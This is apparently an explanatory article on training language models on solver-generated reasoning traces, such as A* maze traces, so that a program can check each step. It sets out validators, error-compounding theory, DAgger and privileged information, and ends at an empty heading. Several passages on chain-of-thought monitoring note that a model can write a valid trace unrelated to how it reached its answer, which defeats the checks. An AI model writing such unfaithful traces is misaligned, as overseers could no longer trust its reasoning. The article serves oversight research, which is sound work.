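# Training language models on solver-generated reasoning traces to make their intermediate steps checkable

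## Solver-written traces and what it takes to check one

A trace is the text between a problem and its answer, and a solver trace is one that a symbolic program prints while it solves the problem. The program, which researchers call the oracle, may be a search algorithm, a logic engine or a code interpreter. A language model trained on solver traces learns to write out the program's steps before it answers a question. Each step the program prints has one exact meaning, so a second program can check what the trained model writes in the same notation.

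Training on solver traces began as a way to make small models better at puzzles, but it also bears on the oversight of AI. An overseer would like to audit a model's intermediate states, which are what the trace records as true at each step, such as which cells of a maze a search has already visited. Steps are auditable if the overseer can check them with reasonable effort and learn something about the answer by doing so. It is hard to determine whether training on solver traces produces such steps, partly because "checkable" can mean several things.

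### How a model learns to write steps

A language model is a predictor of text. Software cuts the text into tokens (words, pieces of words or single symbols), and the model gives a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, describes the many methods of modern AI as mostly ways of harnessing such a predictor, trained on a very large corpus. For a problem x and a recorded text of tokens y₁ to yₘ, training adjusts the model's parameters θ to lower the loss

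L(θ) = −Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

which reaches zero only when the model gives probability 1 to every recorded token. Each prediction in training starts from the recorded text up to that point, even where the model itself would have written something else. Practitioners call this teacher forcing. In use there is no recording to lean on: the model draws a token from its own distribution, appends it and predicts again, so an early slip becomes part of the input for everything after it.

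A model that answers immediately can use only the computation behind a few tokens to solve the problem. Writing out steps gives it more computation and leaves intermediate results in the text, where later predictions can use them. In *Beyond A\**, Lehnert, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), who trained models at Meta to write search steps before a plan, attribute the gain in accuracy to this extra computation. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) accept that models do better on many tasks when they write intermediate tokens first, but find the reasons much less clear.

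The steps for training have to come from somewhere, and there are three main sources.

People can write reasoning traces. GSM8K, a widely used set of about 8,000 school arithmetic problems, includes worked solutions by human writers. But people leave out steps that seem obvious to them, and two correct solutions to the same problem may have no sentence in common. For GSM8K and the harder collection MATH, the creators verified the final answers but not the steps.

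A model can be trained on traces written by another language model, called distilled traces. These are easy to produce on any subject, but they carry over whatever tendencies the first model had. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, an influential reasoning model, instead learned by trial and error, with a reward that depended on its solutions and ignored the content of its traces. Valmeekam and colleagues point out that such training treats a wrong trace that ends in a right answer the same as a correct trace.

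Symbolic solvers are the remaining source. In *Can Transformers Learn to Verify During Backtracking Search?*, Phua, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) describe next-token training on recorded solver traces as a common way to build models that search over their own steps. Backtracking means giving up a failed line of search and returning to an earlier choice, as constraint solvers, planners and theorem provers do. *ChainSearch* (2026) uses this method on Countdown, a game in which the player combines given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target. A modified search algorithm writes the training traces and inserts the word BACK wherever it abandons a branch.

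*FOL-TRACES* (Lee, Liaw and Yogatama, 2025) uses a different kind of solver. Its program builds random formulas in first-order logic, the formal language of "and", "or", "not" and "if", and simplifies them step by step with SymPy, a library for symbolic mathematics. The resulting dataset has 7.4 million training examples. One simplification rule turns "not (sunny or breezy)" into "not sunny and not breezy". A checker can confirm that step in isolation by trying all four combinations of true and false for "sunny" and "breezy". Search traces are harder to check because whether a step is legal depends on the earlier steps in the search.

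Solver traces exist only for problems that someone can state formally and a program can solve, and errors in the program can produce errors in the traces. Valmeekam and colleagues found incorrect traces in fewer than 1% of instances in the maze data used for the Meta models, and wrote their own solver to eliminate them.

Overseers want checkable steps because they already rely on reading reasoning that can't be checked. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one AI agent to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning text. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) saw promise in reading a model's reasoning for signs of intended misbehaviour, but warned that some misbehaviour goes unnoticed and that the opportunity may be fragile. In *What affects chain-of-thought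 monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), OpenAI reports that better base models reason better without writing any steps, and expects monitoring through written reasoning to get harder as models improve. Checking the steps by replaying them in a program would at least not depend on a reader's judgement.

### A* search and its printed form

The best-studied solver traces come from A* (pronounced "A star"), an algorithm that Hart, Nilsson and Raphael published in 1968 for finding a lowest-cost route from a start to a goal. In a maze, it keeps two lists of cells. The open list holds cells it has found but not yet explored from, and the closed list holds cells it has finished with. For each cell n, A* uses g(n), the cost of the best route found so far from the start to n, and h(n), an estimate of the remaining cost from n to the goal.

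At each turn, A* takes the cell with the smallest sum f(n) = g(n) + h(n) from the open list. If that cell is the goal, the search ends and the algorithm recovers the route by tracing each cell back to the one it was reached from. Otherwise, it moves the cell to the closed list, checks the neighboring free cells, and adds new ones to the open list. If a neighbor is already on the open list, A* lowers its g when the new route gives a smaller value.

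For mazes, both research groups use the Manhattan distance as the estimate, h(n) = |x − x_goal| + |y − y_goal|, which is the number of moves needed to reach the goal if there were no walls. A* guarantees a shortest route when the estimate is consistent, meaning that h(n) ≤ c(n, n′) + h(n′) for every pair of neighbours n and n′, where c(n, n′) is the cost of the move between them. Each move changes the Manhattan distance by exactly one and costs one, so the condition holds and a correct run proves that the route it finds is a shortest one.

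Lehnert and colleagues turned this process into text by having the program print a line whenever it changes a list. Putting a cell on the open list prints `create x y cG cH`, and moving it to the closed list prints `close x y cG cH`. x and y are the cell's coordinates, G and H are its g and h values, and the letter c distinguishes costs from coordinates. Each training example contains the problem, the trace and then the plan, which lists one cell per line. The model learns to generate the trace and plan from the problem.

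### Replaying a trace, line by line

The example grid is three cells wide and two high. The start is (0,0) in the bottom left corner, the goal is (2,0) in the bottom right, and a wall fills (1,0) between them, so the only path runs along the top row. A* prints ten lines, and the two right-hand columns show the lists after each line.

| Line | Trace | Open list | Closed list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `create 0 0 c0 c2` | (0,0) | empty |
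| 2 | `close 0 0 c0 c2` | empty | (0,0) |
| 3 | `create 0 1 c1 c3` | (0,1) | (0,0) |
| 4 | `close 0 1 c1 c3` | empty | (0,0), (0,1) |
| 5 | `create 1 1 c2 c2` | (1,1) | (0,0), (0,1) |
| 6 | `close 1 1 c2 c2` | empty | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
| 7 | `create 2 1 c3 c1` | (2,1) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1) |
| 8 | `close 2 1 c3 c1` | empty | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) |
| 9 | `create 2 0 c4 c0` | (2,0) | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1) |
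| 10 | `close 2 0 c4 c0` | empty | (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0) |

The plan is then (0,0), (0,1), (1,1), (2,1), (2,0). The sum f starts at 2 and is 4 from line 3 onwards, because the first estimate did not account for the wall, and going around it adds two moves. This grid is so narrow that the open list never holds more than one cell, so A* never has to choose between cells. Even so, the trace takes 50 tokens, compared with 15 for the plan. On the 30-by-30 mazes that researchers use, traces are often thousands of tokens long.

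A validator is a program that replays a trace against the problem and accepts or rejects it. It keeps its own copy of the maze and of the open and closed lists. When it reads a `create` line after the start, it checks that the cell is free and next to the most recently closed cell, then adds the cell to the open list and stores that neighbour as its parent. When it reads a `close` line, it checks that the cell is on the open list and moves it to the closed list. For example, at line 3 the most recently closed cell is (0,0), and (0,1) is free and next to it, so the step is valid. After line 10, the goal is closed. The validator then follows the parents back from (2,0) to (0,0) and reverses the order, which gives the same plan the model wrote.

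If the model had written `create 1 0 c1 c1` at line 3, the validator would have rejected the trace at that line because the maze has a wall at that cell. The line is otherwise valid: it is well formed, the cell touches the start, and both costs would be correct if the cell were free.

A subtler error is to leave out line 5 and keep everything else. The model closes (0,1) and next writes `close 1 1 c2 c2`. No earlier line put (1,1) on the open list, so the replay stops there. The final plan is still a valid route, and a grader who checked only answers would accept it. Valmeekam and colleagues found this combination of a broken trace and a valid plan when they replayed the output of their own trained maze models.

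The 2026 version of their study lists seven kinds of error, each of which the small grid can illustrate.

| Error | What triggers it | Example in the grid |
|---|---|---|
| Parsing error | Text that does not form a complete `create` or `close` step | `create 0 1 c1`, with one cost missing |
| Wall exploration | A step that names a wall cell | `create 1 0 c1 c1` |
| Invalid neighbour | A `create` for a wall cell or for one not next to the last closed cell | `create 2 1 c3 c1` straight after line 4 |
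| Already closed | An attempt to close a cell a second time | Line 2 written twice |
| Not in open list | A `close` for a cell that is not on the open list | Line 6 without line 5 |
| Trace–plan mismatch | A written plan that differs from the one the replay yields | All ten lines, then a plan through (1,0) |
| Goal not reached | A trace that ends before the goal is closed | The text stops after line 8 |

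The validator parses the whole trace first, and if any part is malformed, it records a parsing error and stops. Otherwise, it reports only the first error it finds. One bad step can make many later steps illegal, for example when a model enters a wall cell and continues building from it, so counting every error would overstate the number of separate mistakes.

Trace validity is the share of traces that the validator accepts. Valmeekam and colleagues mostly report it over outputs with a correct plan rather than over all outputs. Answer accuracy is a separate measure, the share of problems whose final answer is correct regardless of what the trace contains.

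The validator does not test whether the trace or the plan is optimal. If the wall is removed from the small grid and the ten lines are left unchanged, every step is still legal, the goal is still closed and the plan still matches, so none of the seven errors occurs. But a two-move route along the bottom row is now open, and A* would have found it. After closing the start, A* would have created both (1,0) and (0,1), then closed (1,0) first because its f is 2 and that of (0,1) is 4. The published list has no error for omitting a neighbour, giving a wrong cost value, or closing a cell with a higher f before one with a lower f.

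These omissions matter because the trace could show something the plan can't. The plan alone makes it easy to check that the route reaches the goal without crossing a wall, but only the trace, if it is a complete and correct run of A*, also shows that no shorter route exists. A stricter validator that also enforced the costs, the neighbours and the order of closing would therefore let the overseer use the trace to confirm that the plan is optimal.

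### Five things "checkable" can mean

People call traces "checkable" or "verified" based on any one of five properties: the trace parses, each step is legal, the whole trace is a correct run of the solver on the given problem, the answer follows from the trace, or the model used the trace to reach the answer. A validator can establish at most the first four.

Parsing checks only a line's grammar, so `create 7 7 c0 c0` parses even though the small grid has no such cell. Checking whether a step is legal requires the maze and the current state of both lists, and a validator can do this for every step as it goes through the trace.

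As the grid without its wall showed, a trace can be a series of legal steps without being a correct run. Whether a run is correct also depends on the problem. The trace that A* prints for the open grid is correct there, but fails in the walled grid as soon as it creates (1,0). How a program should test for a correct run depends on the solver. Lehnert and colleagues built one set of training data in which A* always broke ties the same way, so each problem had exactly one correct trace and they could compare the model's output with it token by token. In another set, A* broke ties at random, so one problem had several correct traces, and a token-by-token comparison would reject good ones. Replaying the trace and enforcing the solver's rules works for both sets.

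A trace can use A*'s notation without following the A* algorithm. The same group later trained models on traces that an earlier model had written, choosing ones that were shorter than the original and still ended in an optimal plan. The group reports that the resulting model, Searchformer, no longer imitates A*, though it still uses the notation.

An answer can follow from a trace only if the trace contains enough information to determine it. A maze trace does, since replaying it recovers each cell's parent. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with A\* Post-Training* (2026), which applies A* to logical deduction, notes that Meta-style execution traces do not in general determine the proof without extra bookkeeping, which it adds to its own traces. Where the format allows it, a checker can compare the plan the trace implies with the plan the model wrote, and a difference is a trace–plan mismatch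 error. This check is needed because a model can write a different plan even when every step of its trace is legal.

The remaining property is faithfulness, which means that the model's answer depends on the steps it wrote. No validator of this kind can establish faithfulness, because it has only the problem and the finished text. A model that found the route by some other means and wrote a flawless A* trace alongside it would pass every check. Training on solver traces does not establish faithfulness either. *ChainSearch* explicitly does not assume that the trained model runs A* internally or stores alternative search states; the model has learned to predict the text of such searches. To find out whether the written steps affect the answer, researchers have to intervene, for example by altering a step and seeing whether the answer changes.

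Even the more basic checks are impossible for free-form reasoning, because it has no formal grammar and no agreed rule for what makes the next sentence a legal step. R1 can write dozens of pages in response to a simple question, in ordinary language that Valmeekam and colleagues describe as open to several equally valid readings. Attempts to grade such text have relied on people, who must guess what it means, or on other language models, which identify errors unreliably.

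*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) names three ways that monitoring free-form reasoning can fail: the text may lack information the overseer needs, the information may be there but hard to understand, or the monitor may misjudge a clear text. A validator for solver traces largely removes the last two problems, because the notation is fixed and the validator is a short program that someone can test. It doesn't address missing information, so a trace with no errors may still omit whatever actually produced the answer.

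Free-form text is hard to check because its form and meaning vary, not because it is in English. In one experiment, Valmeekam and colleagues rewrote the A* traces as stock sentences, each giving a cell's coordinates, its cost, its heuristic value and the list it is joining. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a general-purpose language model, on the result. Because the sentences kept a fixed form and meaning, they could build a validator for these traces much like the one for the symbolic format.

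## Theory: how errors accumulate when a model imitates a solver

A maze trace can run to thousands of tokens, and the model can get any of them wrong. If a model has a 0.1% chance of error at each step, about 37% of 1,000-step traces (0.999^1000) will have no errors. At 5,000 steps, less than 1% will. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) note in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* that some researchers have considered this kind of decay a fundamental limit on models that generate one token at a time.

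The calculation assumes the same error rate at every step of every problem. Suppose instead that a model makes no errors on 999 problems out of 1,000 and gets every step wrong on the last one. Its average step error is also 0.1%, yet 99.9% of its traces are clean. A model that makes exactly one error in every 1,000-step trace has the same average and no clean traces. At this length, an overseer can infer almost nothing about trace validity from step accuracy alone.

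The loss L(θ) that training lowers is a better guide. When the solver has exactly one trace per problem, the model writes that trace with probability e^(−L), the product of its token probabilities, where L is summed over the whole trace. An average L of 0.05 on new problems means that at least 95% of sampled traces match the solver's exactly, whatever their length. An average of 1 guarantees only 37%, the same figure as in the simple calculation. What the model does after an error doesn't affect these figures, because the trace has already failed.

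### Why the classical bound grows with the square of the length

Next-token training on solver traces is behaviour cloning, in which a learner trains on recorded runs of an expert, here the solver, to predict the expert's next action. Let the horizon H be the number of steps in a run, let each step carry a penalty between 0 and 1, and let ε be the learner's error rate on the states the expert visits. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the learner's total penalty exceeds the expert's by at most εH², and that this excess can grow with the square of H.

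Length enters twice. A longer run has more opportunities for a first error, and more steps remain to be ruined after it. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, give a short informal derivation. The first error comes at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1). If every step from then on is lost, the learner loses H − t + 1 steps, so the expected loss is

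Σₜ ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) · (H − t + 1), for t from 1 to H

which is at most the smaller of H and εH². With ε at 0.1%, the learner loses about 5 steps out of 100 on average, but 368 out of 1,000. A run ten times as long loses about 75 times as many steps.

The assumption that everything after the first error goes wrong is pessimistic, but it has a basis, because the training data contain only states that the expert reached. Once a maze model has closed a cell that was never on the open list, the text records a history that A* can't produce, and no training example shows what to write next. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, point out that on some problems the total error does reach this order. One of their examples, from a 2006 work by Kääriäinen, is close to language modelling. The learner trains by teacher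 forcing, and for small ε the number of mistakes it makes in use grows with H².

The quadratic bound is too pessimistic for auditing. It applies when every lost step adds to the total loss, but a validator accepts or rejects the trace as a whole. A rejected trace counts as one failure however many bad lines follow the first, so the bound falls to εH, which limits the chance of making any error.

Rajaraman and colleagues also found that no alternative to cloning can avoid the H² growth in the worst case. For |S| possible states and N recorded runs, they constructed problems on which every learner loses on the order of |S|H²/N, even if the expert always acts the same way in a given state and the learner can query the expert during training. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (Rajaraman, Han and colleagues, 2021), a follow-up, gives the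 intuition. At each step the learner has a chance of about |S|/N of making a mistake because it never saw the expert act in that state. The chance of at least one mistake by step t is then about |S|t/N, and summing this over all H steps gives a loss on the order of |S|H²/N.

The follow-up also shows that the loss grows only with H^1.5 if the learner knows exactly how each action changes the state, because it can then plan a way back. A language model has this knowledge, since each action adds a token to the text, but it has no way back because the wrong line stays in the text.

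These worst cases involve learners that treat each state separately, like a lookup table. Every prefix of a trace is a different state, so such a learner would learn almost nothing about mazes outside its training data. A transformer uses the same parameters at every position, and what it learns from one prefix can carry over to others.

### When some setting of the model reproduces the solver

Sharing parameters changes the theory a great deal. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, analysed cloning with the log loss, the same loss that language models train on. They assume that the learner's class contains the expert, which here means that some setting of the parameters gives exactly the solver's output. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

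D²(P̂, P\*) ≤ 2 log(|Π|/δ) / n

In this formula:

- Π is the set of models that training could produce, and |Π| is the number of them.
- n is the number of training traces.
- δ is the accepted risk of an unlucky training sample.
- P\* is the distribution of problems and complete traces when the solver writes the traces, and P̂ is the same when the trained model writes them.
- D is the Hellinger distance between two distributions, with D²(P, Q) = Σ (√P(y) − √Q(y))², summed over every pair y of a problem and a trace. D² is 0 for identical distributions and 2 for distributions with no overlap.

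The horizon H does not appear in the bound. If log(|Π|/δ) = 50 and n = 10,000, the squared distance is at most 2 × 50 / 10,000 = 0.01, so the distance is at most 0.1, whether the traces have 100 steps or 100,000.

The theorem is consistent with the calculation of 0.999^1000 because it limits the error over a whole trace, so the error per step has to shrink as traces get longer. If 1% of traces contain an error and errors are spread evenly, the step error is about 1 in 10,000 for traces of 100 steps and 1 in 100,000 for traces of 1,000. If a model's step error stayed at 0.1% however long its training traces were, it would eventually exceed the bound, and one of the theorem's assumptions would have to be false.

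The proof compares whole traces. If the expert always acts the same way in a given state, the probability that the learner departs from the expert somewhere in its own run equals the probability that it would choose a different action somewhere along a recorded expert run. Training limits the probability of disagreement on recorded runs, so it also limits the probability of departure in the learner's own runs, and moving from recorded text to self-written text adds no further loss.

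The older results still hold. If a learner has separate parameters for every step, log|Π| grows in proportion to H. If every step also has its own loss, the total gains a second factor of H and is again quadratic in H.

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction on a simulated walking robot, with horizons from 50 to 500 steps, and on an Atari game, with horizons from 50 to 300. For a given number of expert runs, the performance gap between the learner and the expert did not grow with the horizon. Performance was also largely independent of length in simplified tests on text generation, though they describe those results as more nuanced.

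### A bound on trace validity

The theorem of Foster and colleagues applies directly to validators, although they did not study them. Rohatgi and colleagues observe that for any score between 0 and 1 on complete sequences, the learner's average is at least the expert's average minus D. If a trace scores 1 when the validator accepts it and 0 when the validator rejects it, a correct solver always scores 1. The model's trace validity, taken over all its outputs, is therefore at least 1 − D, which is 90% in the worked example.

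A sharper bound holds because the solver never produces a trace that the validator rejects. For each rejected trace y, P\*(y) is zero, so its term in the sum for D² is P̂(y). These terms add up to the model's total probability of producing a rejected trace, which therefore can't exceed D². In the example, validity is at least 99%. If the training data were faulty, with 1% of the solver's own traces failing the check, the same reasoning would guarantee only 96%.

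The argument holds for any validator that the solver always passes, including a strict one that enforces A*'s costs and its order of closing cells. The argument has no bearing on faithfulness.

The bound covers only problems drawn from the same distribution as the training problems. It does not apply to a model trained on 10-by-10 mazes and tested on 30-by-30 ones, and only measurement can show how fast validity falls as problems grow beyond the training range.

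The worked numbers are only an illustration, even for familiar problems. With δ at 1%, a value of 50 for log(|Π|/δ) allows about 5 × 10¹⁹ models. A network with a million 16-bit parameters has 2^16,000,000 possible settings, so its log|Π| is about 11 million, and the same guarantee would require more than 2 billion traces. Counting settings usually overstates how much data a neural network needs. The theorem also assumes that training finds the setting with the lowest loss. It explains why longer traces need not hurt, but it can't predict the validity of a particular model.

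### When no setting reproduces the solver

Misspecification is the case where the class does not contain the expert. Rohatgi and colleagues measure its effect by comparing the trained model with the best model in the class:

D²(P̂, P\*) ≤ C · (smallest D² in the class) + (an error that vanishes as n grows)

The approximation factor C is how many times larger the trained model's squared distance can be than that of the best model in the class, even with unlimited data. For next-token training with the log loss, they proved that C can be at least proportional to H, written Ω(H). Suppose the best model in the class had a squared distance of 0.0001, which guarantees 99.99% validity. If H = 1,000 and C = H, training could end at a squared distance of 0.1, which guarantees only 90%.

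*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example in which this happens. A model with one parameter θ, between 0 and 1, writes sequences of H binary digits. In a common context, the correct output is a series of fair coin flips. In a rare context, which occurs with probability 1/H, the correct output is all ones. When θ is 0, the model writes coin flips in both contexts. This is exactly right in the common context and wrong in the rare one, so the squared distance is at most 2/H. Raising θ makes ones much more likely in the rare context and slightly more likely in the common one.

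The rare context accounts for only one sequence in H, but log loss adds up over tokens, so a poor fit there adds loss on all H of its tokens and its influence on θ does not fade as sequences get longer. The loss is lowest at θ = 1. For H = 1,000, the model then writes a one with probability 73% instead of 100% in the rare context, and 50.8% instead of 50% in the common context. A bias of 0.8 percentage points is unnoticeable on one token, but over 1,000 tokens it adds about eight ones, half a standard deviation, and the resulting distance between the distributions does not shrink as H grows. Training reduces the loss on the rare case by making the common case worse, and the model still gets the rare case wrong. A model trained on solver traces could suffer the same damage if a few unusual problems had traces it could not represent.

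Rohatgi and colleagues show that the data contain enough information to avoid this. A statistical method called the ρ-estimator, which compares candidate models on complete sequences, keeps C constant at any length, but it is impractical for large networks because it has to search over pairs of models. They also prove that any method that fits the model one step at a time can incur a factor proportional to H. In the case that proves this barrier, however, the steps share no parameters and the best model's squared distance is only 2^−H, so small that multiplying it by H makes no practical difference. The coin-flip example is more worrying because its model shares its parameter across steps and its best error is far larger.

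In November 2026 Jiang and colleagues showed that efficient training can improve on a factor of H for one simple class of models, which choose each binary digit using a weighted sum of fixed features. Their method limits the influence of a few training sequences that would otherwise have an unusually large effect on the parameters. Its factor grows no faster than √H, which is about 32 for H = 1,000. They also proved, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method that returns a model from the same class can improve on √H in general. A transformer learns its features during training, so these results do not directly apply to it.

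The effect of H also depends on the measure of distance. *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL* (Xu, Yuan and Zhan, 2026) uses the joint Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of log(P\*(y)/P̂(y)) over sequences y from the expert. Lowering the log loss is the same as lowering this quantity, which splits exactly into a sum over tokens. If the model never gives a vanishingly small probability to a token that the expert might write, C stays close to 1 at any length. The error from limited data still grows with H/n, but more traces can reduce it.

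Xu and colleagues conclude that the growth of C with H is an artefact of the Hellinger distance. This is only partly reassuring for trace validity, because a small factor is of little use when even the best model under KL is poor. In the coin-flip example, every setting of θ has a KL divergence of at least 0.31 from the target, however large H is, while the smallest squared Hellinger distance falls in proportion to 1/H.

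KL divergence has the practical advantage that an overseer can estimate it from the model's token probabilities when the solver has one trace per problem. In that case, it equals the model's average total loss L per trace on new problems, and the share of the model's traces that match the solver's exactly is at least e^(−L).

### Can a fixed-size network choose the next cell?

Misspecification can arise because the solver uses information missing from the model's input, or because the network can't compute the solver's next step. In A*, the demanding step is choosing the cell with the smallest f from an open list that keeps changing and often grows.

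The maze trace never prints the open list as a whole. To write the next `close` line, the network has to find the cells that have a `create` line but no `close` line, add g and h for each, pick the smallest sum, and break ties as the solver does.

A transformer can look for a smallest value with attention, which scores each earlier position and averages the positions with weights proportional to e^score. If the right cell's score is 5 higher than every other cell's, it receives 60% of the weight among 100 cells but only 13% among 1,000. To keep the right cell dominant, the gap in scores has to grow with the logarithm of the number of cells. The parameters, which are fixed after training, limit how large the gap can be if the values of f stay in a limited range. A network could therefore choose correctly from every open list up to some length and fail on longer ones.

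That makes it plausible that the class contains the solver for mazes up to a fixed size, but doubtful that one fixed network reproduces A* on mazes of every size. The argument covers only a single attention operation, and a network with many layers may find a minimum in other ways. It also doesn't show that training would find parameters that work.

A more detailed trace format can make the steps easier. A solver could print the current open list, or each comparison it makes while finding the minimum, so that predicting each token takes less computation. The traces would be longer, but if the model class then contains the solver, the result of Foster and colleagues suggests that the extra length would reduce accuracy only slightly.

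### Asking the solver about the model's own steps

Cloning gives the learner no examples of what to do after a mistake. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell proposed a remedy in 2011 called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation:

1. Train a learner on recorded expert runs.
2. Let the learner act, and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the expert what it would do in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to the training data, retrain the learner and repeat from step 2.

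The expert can be a program, such as the near-optimal planning algorithm that Ross and colleagues used when they tested DAgger on the video game Super Mario Bros.

Their guarantee depends on how easily the expert can recover from a mistake. Let ε now be the learner's error rate on the states it reaches itself, and let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterwards. The learner's extra cost is then at most uεH. If recovery takes only a few steps, u is small and this bound grows in proportion to H instead of H².

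A single illegal line makes a trace invalid whatever follows, so labels for what to write after that line can't directly raise the share of valid traces. If the goal is to copy exactly a solver that produces one trace per problem, every error-free prefix the model writes is already part of the solver's own trace. Querying the solver for the next line then provides nothing that running it on more problems would not.

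DAgger could still help when the model takes a legal step that the solver would not have taken and needs to know how to continue, when the final plan is worth saving even after a bad line, or when the trace format lets the model withdraw an error. Foster and colleagues found that when the policy class contains the expert and the steps share parameters, no method of querying the expert improves on cloning in the worst case. They still expect querying to help in practice, and name misspecification as one factor their result may not account for.

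Solvers suit the expert's role because they can supply the next step from so many partial traces. Given a legal partial A* trace, a program can replay the text as a validator does, rebuild the two lists and print the next line. Research on sentence parsing has long used a similar device, the "dynamic oracle". *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) describes dynamic oracles as defining the right action for every state of a parser, including states off the correct path. It applies the idea to a system that searches for passages of text, where the known set of correct passages supplies every label without extra annotation.

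*Sequence-Structured Decision Learning for Branch-and-Bound in Mixed-Integer Linear Programming* (2026) trains a rule to make decisions inside a solver that divides a problem into smaller ones. Algorithmic experts label the states that the rule leads to, and the rule does not write traces.

Solver labels can take a lot of computation to produce. *Imitation Learning for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2026), a review, calls this a key limitation of DAgger, because the expert typically has to solve an optimisation problem again at each decision. Printing the next line of an A* trace only requires replaying the trace, but finding the best continuation from an arbitrary state could require a new search.

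The solver cannot continue from a malformed prefix. Suppose the model has written `create 1 0 c1 c1` in the small grid, where (1,0) is a wall. A* never puts a wall cell on its open list, so no solver state matches the text, and the next line cannot be generated. Researchers would have to cut the trace before the bad line, or add a line to the notation that cancels an error and change the validator to accept it.

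*Student-Centered Distillation Narrows the Agentic Gap Between Small and Large LLMs* (2025) gives related reasons why DAgger does not transfer directly to language-model agents: DAgger needs well-defined states and reliable labels, and a teacher model can be wrong. The paper's method corrects the first error in a student model's run and lets the student continue. A solver gives reliable labels, and the states are well defined up to the first illegal line.

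More labels do not remove every source of error. The Ω(H) barrier of Rohatgi and colleagues also covers some interactive methods. They name Forward, which trains a separate predictor for each step on the states that the earlier predictors reach, but they do not name DAgger. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) reports another kind of failure, in an experiment where language models wrote programs to simulate games. An oracle labelled the states that the learned policy visited, and the labels included examples that revealed a rare rule of the game, but the model could not infer the rule from them.

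Since 2025, several groups have adapted DAgger to language models, usually with a stronger language model as the expert. *Decoupling KL and Trajectories* (2026) shows that a common form of this training, in which a student model writes the text and the expert supplies target probabilities for each next token, matches DAgger's retraining step. *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026) mixes turns by the student and the expert, and trains the student on the expert's action in every state they reach. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections* (2025), the expert takes over at a random point in the student's run and finishes it, so DAgger's formal guarantee no longer applies.

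A literature search found no experiment in which a solver supplied the next step for a language model's own partial traces, though one may exist. The closest is *Guided Stream of Search*, in which Moon, Park and Song (2024) started with a model trained on search traces for 500,000 Countdown problems. When the model's search failed, they found the point where it had left a known optimal solution and replaced one of the branches it had explored there with the solution's next step. They deleted everything after that step and let the model continue. They repeated this for the remaining steps where necessary, then trained the model on the searches that succeeded.

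Accuracy rose by 13% over the starting model, and by 20% after further training by trial and error. Moon and colleagues edited failed searches because giving the model the solution's first steps produced traces to which it assigned low probability. The average loss on successful traces was 0.11 when the model was given one step and 0.35 when it was given all three. They feared that training on such text would damage the model's ability to search.

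Moon and colleagues fix the solution in advance, so no solver responds to the state the model has reached. The original search program might not have been able to produce an edited trace, because a step from the known solution replaces the program's choice of branch. They judged success by the answer, so the gain in accuracy doesn't show whether the corrected model's traces would pass a validator more often.

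## What the solver knows and the learner cannot see

A solver can pick its next step using information that never appears in the text, such as a random number, an internal score or the answer to the problem. This information is called privileged because the learner has no access to it when it has to write the steps itself. A model can train on unlimited traces of this kind and still be unable to predict the solver's steps.

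### Imitation copies an average

Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, worked out what a learner acquires from a teacher with privileged information. Let s be the full state, which the teacher sees, and o = f(s) the part of it that the learner sees. If the learner can represent every policy that depends only on o, and training finds the best of them, the result is

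π_IL(a | o) = E[ π_teach(a | S) | f(S) = o ]

where π(a | ·) is the probability of taking action a. The right-hand side takes all the full states that look like o to the learner and averages the teacher's behaviour over them, weighted by how often each occurs in training. The imitation gap is the loss that comes from acting on this average.

The average can be much worse than what the learner could have achieved alone. In one of their examples there are four doors. The first opens only with a long code and gives a reward of 1. Of the other three, one gives 2 and two give −2, and their positions change every time. A teacher who knows the positions always gets 2. A learner that imitates this teacher opens one of the three at random, for an average of (2 − 2 − 2)/3, or about −0.67. The learner could have worked out the code and got 1 every time, but the teacher never uses the code, so no demonstration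 contains it.

### Guessing among four branches

Suppose every problem starts with a choice of four branches, each ten steps long, and only one leads to the goal. The solver finds the answer before it starts printing, so it prints only the ten steps of the successful branch. Each branch is the right one equally often, and the learner can't predict from the problem which one it is.

If the learner gives the branches probabilities p₁ to p₄, its average loss on the first step is −¼(log p₁ + log p₂ + log p₃ + log p₄). This is smallest when all four probabilities are 1/4, where it equals log 4, or about 1.39. Probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 raise it to 1.82. More data can't bring the loss below log 4.

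The other nine steps are easy, because each cell on a branch has only one successor. In every training trace, the solver entered the right branch and never had to turn back, so the model doesn't turn back either, even when it has guessed the wrong branch.

Every step in every trace is legal, and every output with a correct answer has a valid trace, but only 25% of answers are correct. A validator that also requires the trace to reach the goal rejects the other 75%, though only at the last line, where a simple check of the answer would have caught the same failures. If the validator accepts a trace, an auditor knows that the route is valid but can't tell whether the model worked out which branch to take or guessed correctly, because both produce the same text.

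The problem barely raises the training loss. In a trace of 1,000 tokens, one such guess adds 0.0014 to the average loss per token. Five guesses in a row add 0.007, even though only one trace in 1,024 then reaches the goal.

### When the answer is in the problem but out of reach

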